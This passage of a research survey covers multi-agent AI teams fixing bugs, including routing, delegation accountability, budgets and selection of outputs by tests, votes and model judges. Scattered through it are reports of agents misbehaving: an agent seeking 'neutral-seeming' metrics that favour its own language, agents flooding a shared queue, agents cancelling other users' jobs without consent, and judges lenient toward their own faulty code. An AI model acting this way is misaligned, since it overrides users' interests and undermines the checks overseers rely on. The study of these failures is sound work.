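| EvoRouter-4B | 68.7 | 52.6 | 94.0 |

Of the 14 earlier routers, 11 did worse than the best single model on the two new kinds of task combined, and all 14 did worse on code. EvoRouter did not fall below the single model in either comparison, although its smallest version beat it by less than two points on code. During EvoRouter's training, one language model periodically read the records of many runs and wrote general rules, such as when extra agents stop helping. A second model used these rules to give the router detailed feedback on its plans. The finished router is a language model and accounts for about a fifth of the total computation.

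Other tests on unfamiliar tasks gave similar results. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), always using the largest model scored 64.5%, while the routers RouterDC and GraphRouter scored 44.6% and 52.5%. The paper's own router scored slightly higher than the largest model, at 66.1%. None of the routers in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) beat the best single model on unfamiliar tasks when cost was ignored. To beat it, a router has to identify tasks on which the best model fails and a generally weaker one succeeds. Some of those successes may be luck, which no router can predict. *SeLMRoute* (2026) found that a careful description of what a question requires helps a router with new datasets. For a wholly new subject, the router still needs evidence of how the models perform on it.

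A trained router can also become less accurate when one of its models is replaced. When Ghosh and Chakraborty (2026) tested this in *Route, Communicate, and Reason*, accuracy on a test of academic knowledge fell from 78.2% to 60.1% without recalibration, and had recovered only to 71.4% after ten batches of questions. With recalibration on 64 sample questions, accuracy initially fell by at most nine points and soon recovered. Adding a model may be easier than replacing one, since MasRouter improved slightly when Yue and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3, which had not been part of its training.

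Developers of new routers ran nearly all of these comparisons, mostly on questions with short, checkable answers, so the results are weak evidence about long jobs such as fixing bugs. A company that has good tests but no record of how each model does on the company's bugs would probably do better to start with a cascade. The cascade would also build that record, because each check shows whether the cheap model fixed the bug.

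### Who answers for work that agents have passed on?

A bug can go through several agents before one of them fixes it. For example, the lead gives it to a helper, the helper finds a database fault, and a specialist repairs the database. If the repair deletes customer records, the company needs to know who was responsible for what.

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for a chain in which agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A has no agreement with C and often can't observe C's work. B therefore checks that work, signs a statement of the result and sends it to A together with its own. A then checks B's work and whether B checked C's work properly. B remains answerable to A for the whole task, so if C's mistake causes a loss, A claims against B, and B claims against C.

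In a long chain of delegation, the person who set the task can hardly inspect an agent five steps away. The proposal therefore includes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. A permanent record shows who delegated what to whom, and each agent passes on only the permissions the next one needs. The paper also warns against placing people in the chain merely to take the blame for outcomes they don't really control.

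An agent cannot accept responsibility in quite the way a human contractor does. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a scientist is careful partly because a failure can affect their own future. When an AI agent fails, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down deposits, forfeited if they fail, but in practice the money would come from whoever deployed the agent. A firebreak therefore seems to need a person or company behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes signed credentials that explicitly link an agent to that person or company. In its example, Alice, the accountable owner of an agent, authorises it to trade up to $50,000 between two stated times.

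Many of these mechanisms suit open markets in which agents have different owners, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes them without a trial. In the bug-fixing team, one company runs every agent, so a claim by one agent against another would only move the company's own money. The delegation record can still show whether the lead sent the bug to the wrong helper, the specialist wrote a bad repair or a check wrongly accepted it. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formal method for dividing responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain. That could help the company decide which agent's permissions to tighten, but the company would normally still have to answer to the customer.

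## How is a budget set, divided and enforced?

When an agent hands a bug to another agent, it also commits some of the company's money, and without a limit, nobody may notice how much until the invoice arrives. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of a system's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The system had no spending limit, no rule for stopping and no live record of costs.

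Ordinary use can be expensive too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, twelve times the bug-fixing team's whole budget. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes how fast such spending can grow. If use doubled every month, a limit based on the first month's use would cover only an eighth of the demand three months later.

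### Five kinds of budget

| Budget | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The text that agents read and write | The bill, since a token costs far more on some models than on others |
| Money | The bill | How long people wait for the result |
| Time | How long people wait | The bill, since forty agents can spend forty times as much as one in the same hour |
| Tool calls | How often agents search, run or edit something | How much text each call returns for the model to read |
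| Number of agents | How many can run | How much each one spends |

These measures often diverge. If an agent needs 15 minutes for each bug, one agent would take ten hours to work through all 40 and forty agents would take 15 minutes, but the company would pay for 40 attempts either way. A team usually costs more, because its agents also have to read assignments and reports. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found that teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents on one programming benchmark.

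Token use also grows faster than the amount of work, because an agent rereads its history in every round. If each round adds *t* tokens to the history, an agent that runs for *n* rounds reads *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At 2,000 tokens a round, the history reaches 60,000 tokens after 30 rounds, but the agent has read 930,000. After 60 rounds it has read 3.66 million, almost four times as much for twice the work. Providers charge less for cached text, which they have recently processed and stored, but it can still make up most of the bill. It accounted for about 59.5% of estimated cost in TraceLab, one of the studies that Liu and Li (2026) review in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*. Two agents running 30 rounds each would read about half as much as one agent running 60, so splitting a job can save tokens if neither agent needs the other's findings.

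A limit on tool calls controls spending only indirectly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents difficult questions to answer by searching the web. In one set of runs, the average question cost 9.9 cents. About 16 tool calls, at a tenth of a cent each, accounted for 1.6 cents of that, and tokens accounted for the rest. Liu and colleagues still limited tool calls, partly because it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need.

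A harness can enforce several limits and stop the agent when it reaches any of them. Ye and Tan combine the limits into a single figure, the largest share of any limit used so far. For an agent that has used 30% of its money and 85% of its time, the figure is 85%.

### From estimate to hand-back

Enforcing a budget starts with estimating a task's cost, usually from similar past tasks. The same agent can spend very different amounts on the same task between runs because it explores different paths and makes different mistakes. A cap set at the average cost would therefore cut off many runs that needed only a little more.

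The harness then reserves the money before the agent starts. If it only checked the balance, it could approve two $4 attempts against the same remaining $5, and the agents could spend $8.

While the agent works, the harness deducts the cost of each model call from the agent's budget. The exact cost is usually available only when the call ends, so a call can exceed the budget before the harness can stop the agent. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it. A stricter harness can calculate the most a call could cost by counting the tokens in the prompt before sending it and limiting the length of the reply. If that maximum is 14 cents and the agent has 12 cents left, the harness doesn't make the call.

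A warning before the budget runs out gives the agent a chance to finish properly. Ye and Tan suggest 80% of the budget as a possible threshold. At 100%, the harness makes no more calls for that agent. It should also shut down any programs the agent has left running, because they can keep using other resources.

The last step is to hand back partial work. An agent with no money left can't write a summary, so the harness has to reserve enough for one final reply or save the agent's files and test results itself. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent that ran out of tool calls could still give an answer based on what it had found. For an unfixed bug, a test that reproduces the fault and a note on the likely cause could save the next agent from starting over. Any unspent money goes back to the team.

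### Dividing the $200

Ye and Tan put the usual reserve for coordination and unexpected costs at 10–15% of the total budget. The bug-fixing team reserves 20%, or $40 of its $200, and divides the other $160 equally among the bugs, with $4 for each.

Giving each bug an equal share protects the others if one agent gets stuck, but a rigid $4 cap would rule out every $6 attempt with the strong model. The team avoids this by returning unspent money to a pool. Each bug first gets a $1 cheap attempt and a $0.50 check, which we assume makes no errors. On average, 24 bugs pass and return $2.50 each, or $60 in total. The 16 that fail have $40 left, so $100 is available for 16 strong attempts, which cost $96. The harness can raise the cap for each failed bug as money becomes available.

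The total of $156 leaves the reserve untouched, but it assumes the average of 16 failures. The $160 can't pay for a seventeenth strong attempt, and if each bug has an independent 40% chance of failing, there will be more than 16 failures about 43% of the time. The full $200 covers 23 failures, and the chance of more is only about 1%. The margin is smaller in practice because the lead agent also pays for its own planning and reading from the reserve.

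Equal shares make sense when the team doesn't know which bugs are hard. If it does know, it can give harder bugs more money. Agents can also request money from the lead, although Ye and Tan recommend capping requests because agents may ask for more than they need.

### Budgets inside budgets

A spending limit on each agent does not limit the team's total spending if agents can create more agents. Suppose every agent may spend $4. A lead creates ten helpers, and each helper creates ten of its own. There are now 111 agents, which can spend $444 without any of them breaking the rule.

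Nested budgets close this gap by taking a new agent's money out of its creator's budget. If an agent has a budget *R*, its own spending plus the amounts it gives its helpers, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, can't exceed *R*. A lead with $160 might give $20 to a helper responsible for five related bugs. That helper can give its own helpers at most $20 in total, so the whole team stays within $160 however many levels there are. Tokens and tool calls can be divided in the same way. Helpers that run in parallel can all use the same hour, though, so each one inherits the deadline instead of a share of the time.

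Ye and Tan tested nested budgets on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing up to 100,000 tokens for each topic. The accounting worked, in that the lead never allocated more than the total. But an agent can still overspend within a single call, as one did when it overran its 40,000 tokens. Ye and Tan also compared eight common software kits for building agents. All eight could limit rounds and running time, but none had nested budgets built in.

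Accounting becomes harder when the agents run on different computers. If the lead sends a helper $20 and the network delivers the message twice, a poorly designed system would credit the helper with $40. If the helper's computer crashes, the lead may not know how much of the $20 the helper had spent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses these cases with credit that only one agent can hold at a time, and its accounts include spending whose outcome is still uncertain.

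### Telling an agent what it has left

A developer can also put the remaining budget in the prompt and leave the agent to manage it. Ye and Tan cite an earlier method called TALE, which put a token budget in the prompt and reduced token use by 68%, while accuracy fell by less than 5%. But TALE's developers found that models often exceed a tight budget.

A hard cap gives a much firmer limit, but an agent that doesn't know about the cap can't plan for it. Liu and colleagues tested agents that had a hard cap and knew about it. After every tool call, their software added a short message with the number of calls used and remaining. The first message also included advice on how to work with a large or small budget.

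The largest improvement came in programming. An agent running Gemini 3 Flash worked on 500 tasks fixing bugs in real software, with a hard cap on tool calls.

| Cap on calls | Told what remains? | Tasks solved | Average calls | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.5¢ |
| 50 | Yes | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.9¢ |
| 60 | No | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.4¢ |
| 70 | No | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.6¢ |
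| 70 | Yes | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.3¢ |

With a cap of 50 calls, the informed agent solved about 50% more tasks than the uninformed one at almost the same cost. Both agents used nearly all their calls, so the uninformed agent was probably often still investigating when the harness stopped it. The informed agent's advantage shrank from 18.6 points to 7 when the cap rose to 70, which fits this explanation.

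In web search, agents often had the opposite problem and stopped with most of their budget unused. Gemini 2.5 Pro could make 100 searches per question but made about 14 on average, either because it had settled on an answer or because it was stuck. It answered 12.6% of the questions correctly, at 9.9 cents per question. An informed agent limited to ten searches did about as well, scoring 12.8% for 6.8 cents, or 31% less. An uninformed agent with the same limit spent less than the informed one, 5.2 cents, but scored only 10.3%. These models are old, and newer ones may manage their budgets better without the message, but adding it costs very little.

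### Stopping early

A team can save more by stopping an agent once its work seems good enough, even if some budget remains. This is risky because it relies on a check, often made by the agent itself. Liu and colleagues built a search agent that checks each answer against the clues in the question, then decides whether to accept it, keep looking or try another approach. In one version, the agent stopped at the first answer that passed its own check. In another, it used the remaining budget for new attempts, and a model then picked the best answer.

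| Test | Stops at first accepted answer | Uses the remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (web research in Chinese) | 39.1% | 46.0% |
| HLE-Search (academic questions) | 23.0% | 27.0% |

Stopping early lost 4 to 7 percentage points, evidently because the agent sometimes accepted a wrong answer. The bug-fixing team has a better reason to stop if a reliable test passes, since more attempts at a fixed bug would add nothing.

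Ye and Tan report much larger savings on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code while another tested it and asked for revisions. Limited teams had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and saw how much they had used. Unlimited teams had no token limit and up to six rounds. Limited teams used an average of 3,461 tokens, 90% fewer than the 34,606 used by unlimited teams, but solved 52.9% of the problems compared with 60.0%.

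That difference is five problems, 42 solved against 37. Ye and Tan note that it isn't statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the test could easily miss a real loss of this size. The experiment also changed several things at once. The limited teams used so few tokens that the 50,000-token cap can rarely, if ever, have stopped a run, so the round limit and the messages about usage probably produced most of the saving. They also made token use much more predictable: its standard deviation, a measure of how much runs differ, fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200. Avoiding a few very long runs may be worth more to a company than the average saving.

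A limit can also be too tight for the task. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, a model solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit. With the 30-second limit, the model ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles, which accounts for most of its failures.

### When agents compete for one budget

The bug-fixing agents all serve one company, and the lead can decide whose bug matters most. Many shared budgets have no such lead. For example, several researchers may each send an agent to use the same allowance, and each agent knows mainly what its own user wants. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone, running five models through 77 scenarios in four environments. The separate agents could message each other, but the users as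 a group did worse with them in all four environments.

The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the environments. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value. The third row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic also rebooked the displaced patient.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
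|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, agents placed group food orders and made bookings. A single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

In one token-budget scenario, four researchers have 92 overnight jobs that need 288 million tokens, but their budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 40 jobs for an executive review on Monday, while Rosa says her two can wait until Friday. The jobs start automatically, and if nobody cancels any, the budget runs out about a third of the way through, with almost everything unfinished. Somebody has to decide early which jobs to drop, but no agent has that responsibility.

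Agents became less likely to act as the group grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models more often interfered with other users' jobs, stopping or shrinking them without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, according to a model that judged the records. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, presumably because cancelling almost any job was better than letting all of them fail.

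Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that was told to put the budget where it would do the most good. This raised the score by 13 to 57 percentage points, depending on the version and the size of the group. The leader helped whether it alone controlled the jobs or only gave advice. When it was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent serving everyone. That comparison favours the leader somewhat, because the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

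In the merging queue, stated priorities seemed to matter more than the leader. Separate agents reached 97% of the best result when they knew the order of importance and a leader announced which change to drop, although this test had only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 did about as well without a leader once its agents knew the priorities. A leader barely helped with group orders, where the main problem seemed to be agents checking out before they had read their messages. Blocking checkout until they had read them fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues just ran the orders again.

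This suggests that the engineer should give the lead a list of the 40 bugs, ranked by importance, before the work starts. Otherwise the lead may divide the money fairly and leave too little for a strong attempt at the most important ones.

Studying these problems also takes a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues are turning 74 of the scenarios into a benchmark called MAMUBench, and running each scenario once with separate Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

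### What a spending limit misses

Anthropic reports an experiment in which agents competed for a queue with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote small programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the queue accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. As in the game-building test, similar agents made the same choice.

A token budget would hardly have helped. An agent uses tokens to write such a program once, and after that the program can send requests without using the model. A cap on the agent's tool calls would not count those requests either. The queue needs its own limit, such as a maximum number of requests from each agent per minute.

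Harm to data is even less closely related to cost. Liu and Li treat risk as separate from both resource use and money, because an agent may use no more tokens to change or delete a record than to read it. A bug-fixing agent could spend its whole $4 reading code without doing any damage, or delete a customer database with its last 10 cents if its permissions allowed it. Only the limits on its tools and decisions address that risk directly.

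## How does a team choose among competing outputs?

A team with money left in its budget can pay for another attempt at fixing a bug, but the extra attempt only helps if the team can tell which attempt is right. To choose, the team uses a selector, which picks one of several candidates for the same sub-task or combines them into a new one. Some selectors, such as software tests, run without a model, while others rely on the judgement of agents or people.

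### Coverage and the selection ceiling

Suppose each attempt at a bug succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is therefore:

*coverage* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The cheap model fixes a bug 60% of the time, so three attempts give 94% coverage. About 37 of the 40 bugs would have at least one correct fix among their candidates.

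Coverage overstates what the team delivers, because it counts a bug as fixed even if the team hands in one of the wrong candidates. Suppose a test passes every correct fix and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the team picks at random among the candidates that pass. A candidate passes with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and only the first part of that sum comes from correct fixes. A passing candidate is therefore right with this probability:

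*ceiling* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

More attempts make it more likely that at least one candidate passes the test, but they don't make a passing candidate more likely to be right. If 60% of candidates are right and the test accepts all of those and a quarter of the wrong ones, the success rate can't exceed 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%, however many attempts the team makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates the success rate for a given number of attempts by multiplying this ceiling by the chance that at least one candidate passes.

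| Attempts per bug | Coverage | Bugs with a correct fix handed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 85.7% |

With three attempts at every bug, the team would hand in about 33 correct fixes and 6 wrong ones, and one bug would have no passing fix. At $1 per attempt and $0.50 per check, this costs $180. The team can get the same result for about $83 by trying one fix at a time and stopping at the first that passes, since later candidates would be no more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early saved 5–25% of the budget with about the same success.

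The formula for coverage also assumes that every bug is equally hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an old and small model, averaged a 27% success rate per try on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have given 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Extra attempts can do harm when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the cheap model always fixes 24 of the 40 bugs and never fixes the other 16. With one attempt per bug, about four wrong fixes pass the test. If the team tries each failing bug up to three times, about nine pass, and the number of correct fixes stays at 24. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tests. A few attempts solved the easy tasks, and wrong answers were more likely to pass on the hard ones that remained.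 If a wrong answer does enough harm relative to the value of a right one, the best number of attempts is zero.

### Tests and proof checkers

An executable test runs a candidate and compares what it does with what it should do. This takes few resources and doesn't depend on how convincing the candidate looks. But *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of coverage, reports that software tests can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones.

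The fraction *f* also depends on which model wrote the code. Iyengar ran HumanEval's original tests on programs written by 17 models, then used a larger set of tests to find out which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler. A team that upgrades its model should measure *f* again, since the old value may be far too low.

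With a formal proof checker such as Lean, *f* is practically zero, so the team can deliver everything it covers. An agent can then make hundreds of attempts with almost no risk of accepting a wrong proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent working this way solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent that just alternated between writing proofs and checking them solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest.

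The checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes using AI to prove a 50-year-old conjecture about a number system that contains infinitely large numbers. After Lean accepted the proof, Abramov asked people who knew the field whether the statement matched the conjecture, and they thought it did. Apart from a mismatched statement, only a bug in Lean could make such a proof wrong.

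### Voting

A majority vote picks the answer that most agents give. It works for numbers, multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions, where matching answers are easy to identify. Two correct bug fixes may be written differently, so the agents would have to vote on a question such as whether a particular fix works.

If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a fairly small gain for three times the cost.

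Voters that run on the same model are rarely independent. Suppose three voters, each right 60% of the time, share a single verdict half the time and vote independently otherwise. Their majority is right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 64.8% = 62.4% of the time, which is half the gain they would get if they always voted independently. Adding more such voters would raise the majority's accuracy toward 80%, rather than the 100% that fully independent voters would approach.

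*Odds Law* (2026) gives a way to convert correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If the correlation between any two voters is *r*, then *n* voters are worth:

*effective votes* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The three voters in the example have a correlation of 0.5 and count as 1.5 independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent voters.

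Real correlations can be much higher. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studied votes by language models on financial trades and found a correlation of 0.96, which made three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single voter, while a majority of equally accurate independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time.

A majority vote can fail even when the voters are different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote can also fail because the right answer is rare. In Iyengar's data, the accuracy of majority votes among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's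 answers to MATH problems stayed near 43%, even with enough attempts for coverage to reach 98%.

A team can require more than a simple majority if accepting a bad fix is worse than rejecting a good one. Three independent voters with 60% accuracy would approve a bad fix by majority 35.2% of the time, but unanimously only 6.4% of the time. However, they would also approve a good fix unanimously only 21.6% of the time. If the voters share a single verdict half the time and vote independently otherwise, unanimous approval of a bad fix rises to 23.2%, so requiring unanimity gives much less protection than it seems to. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to estimate how often they err together, and then sets the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is.

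### Scores, comparisons and tournaments

When there is no good test and the answers are too varied for a vote, a model can act as judge. In the simplest version, it scores each candidate and the team uses the one with the highest score. Scoring is difficult because the judge has to apply the same standard each time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises asking a judge which of two outputs is better instead of how good each one is.

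A team can arrange pairwise comparisons as a tournament. A knockout among eight candidates takes seven comparisons, because each one eliminates a candidate. A round robin, which compares every pair, takes 28. In a knockout, however, one wrong judgment can eliminate the best candidate. If the judge recognises the better of two candidates 80% of the time, the best of the eight wins all three of its rounds only 51% of the time. In a round robin, a good candidate can lose one comparison through a wrong judgment and still finish first.

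The agents that produced the candidates shouldn't decide how to compare them. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the resulting conflict with a contest to see which version performed best. In one run, the agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust.

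Some judges are now very accurate, but models differ widely. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult items with objectively correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the correct label 96.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and GPT-4o 66.7%. Doing well on one benchmark doesn't guarantee doing well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at predicting which chatbot answers people preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A company would do better to test possible judges on some bugs it has already resolved than to rely on benchmark results.

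More judges help only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones. Of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judges, and using the majority of nine verdicts instead of one barely changed the results. On difficult science questions, the judges' errors were less alike, and nine verdicts added 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, with the largest gain when there were 64 candidates to choose from.

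A judge can also reject correct work. In one set of real software tasks, an agent's single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Success fell to 25.1% when the team used the attempt only if a model judge was at least 50% confident in it, because the team had no second candidate when the judge rejected a correct change. Iyengar's method for choosing the threshold therefore used no judge for a single attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

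### What model judges favour

Judges may also prefer candidates for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured several such biases with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. A score of +0.76 means the judge chose the favoured kind of answer 76 percentage points more often than the other kind. Norman and colleagues instead used real pairs of chatbot answers and measured how far a judge's choices departed from an even split between the two positions.

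| Bias | Soumik (5 judges) | Norman and colleagues (21 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Position: favours the first or second answer shown | 0.04 at most | 0.002 to 0.192 |
| Length: favours longer answers | −0.12 to +0.44 | Correlation below 0.011 |
| Style: favours headings, bullets and other formatting | +0.10 to +0.76 | Not measured |

The highest position score, 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, means that the judge chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 in this test but no more than 0.04 in Soumik's. Soumik's test used two identical answers, which may have made it easy for the judge to call a tie.

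The results for length also differ because the tests differed. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding anything useful, and three of the five judges preferred the padded version. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Length made almost no difference in the ordinary answers that Norman and colleagues used. So padding seems to be a problem mainly with some judges, or when an agent has learned that long answers win.

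Style had the strongest effect. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Stripping the formatting from every candidate before judging should remove most of this effect at no cost.

Many judges also favour outputs from their own model or model family. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge how agents handled customer complaints, and each gave its biggest advantage to agents from its own family. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts self-preference at 10–25%, based on earlier work. Such figures may be too high, because a strong model can prefer its own answers for being better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*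 (2026) points out. But quality can't explain the finding in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models are most lenient towards their own work when it is incorrect code or a harmful action, which is when a team most needs an accurate judge.

A judge that can open files and run programs can still be swayed by suggestion, even when it has all the evidence it needs. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had to reorganise a folder, and the judge confirmed that all 21 files had moved. When the prompt contained a biasing cue, the judge confirmed the same fact but failed the agent on a reading of the instructions that it called "debatable".

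Reversing the order of the candidates reveals a judge's steady position bias, which repeating the question in the same order doesn't. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their verdicts but still had position biases above 0.10. The usual method is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. When Soumik combined this method with a list of criteria and an instruction to reason step by step, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people's preferences 11.5 percentage points more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by 7.5 points to 71%, the best result in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

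*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that a judge should grade records kept by other systems instead of the agent's own account of its work. For a bug fix, the judge would read the test log and the changed code, but not the agent's explanation of why the fix is correct. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a new agent with no memory of the work had to review every result.

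### Merging and discussion

Instead of choosing one candidate, a team can have an agent merge several, for instance by taking the code change from one fix and the more thorough test from another. Some systems repeat this over many layers of agents. The merged version can be right even if every original was partly wrong, so the coverage of the originals no longer limits the result. It can also contain faults that none of the originals had, so the team has to test it as a new candidate.

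Discussion among agents can also produce an answer that none of them had at the start. Discussion probably helps most when correct reasoning is easy to recognise once one of them has proposed it.

Discussion works badly when only a minority of agents hold the decisive evidence. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that held different facts, discussed the options and then voted. The facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong option, so the group seemed to agree from the start. Each model made 400 of these decisions, and only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose correctly. Anthropic compares the failures to those of human groups, where people keep quiet about what only they know or give up once a consensus forms.

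Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would create the opposite problem. Anthropic also tested how well an agent makes decisions from four reports when one source sometimes lies. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent has to judge whether each claim is sound instead of relying on a general rule about trust. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), one team had an agent called the "Minority Evidence Adjudicator" examine every claim that departed from the consensus and either accept it or explain what was wrong with it. For the simpler problem of scattered facts, the bug-fixing team could give one agent all the evidence about a bug.

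Communication is more useful when agents can measure their progress. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share findings through a common folder while they worked. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, communicating teams did as well as four times as many independent agents. In another task, agents had to write the smallest accurate program they could for recognising handwritten digits. Four communicating agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. Each agent could see at once whether another's idea made the program smaller. Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better when little computation was available or there was no clear measure of progress.

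Agents that talk to each other too early tend to settle on the same idea. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) call the shared line of reasoning an "idea basin" and built a mathematical prover to escape it. The prover first explores alternative approaches, and then a team checks each promising answer. The researchers tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

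| Arrangement | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 8 | 35% |
| Team of four | 13 | 57% |
| Separate exploration and checking phases | 18 | 78% |

With so few problems, the size of each gain is uncertain, but the best arrangement solved more than twice as many as the independent agents. Other systems separate the phases in similar ways. *Iteris* (2026), a system for research in computational mathematics, has one agent plan and another try side ideas, because a planner working from the project's own files tends to keep improving the current approach. The instructions reproduced in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) give new agents the task and the sources without the favoured hypothesis. Agents share their findings only after recording them. For a persistent bug, the lead could likewise have two agents diagnose it independently, then have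 a third check both diagnoses.

### A person's choice

The engineer may know things that tests and judges miss, such as which customers rely on an odd behaviour that a fix would remove. But people also overlook mistakes, and their time is short. With three candidates for each of the 40 bugs, the engineer would have one minute per candidate, so it makes sense to narrow the field with tests first.

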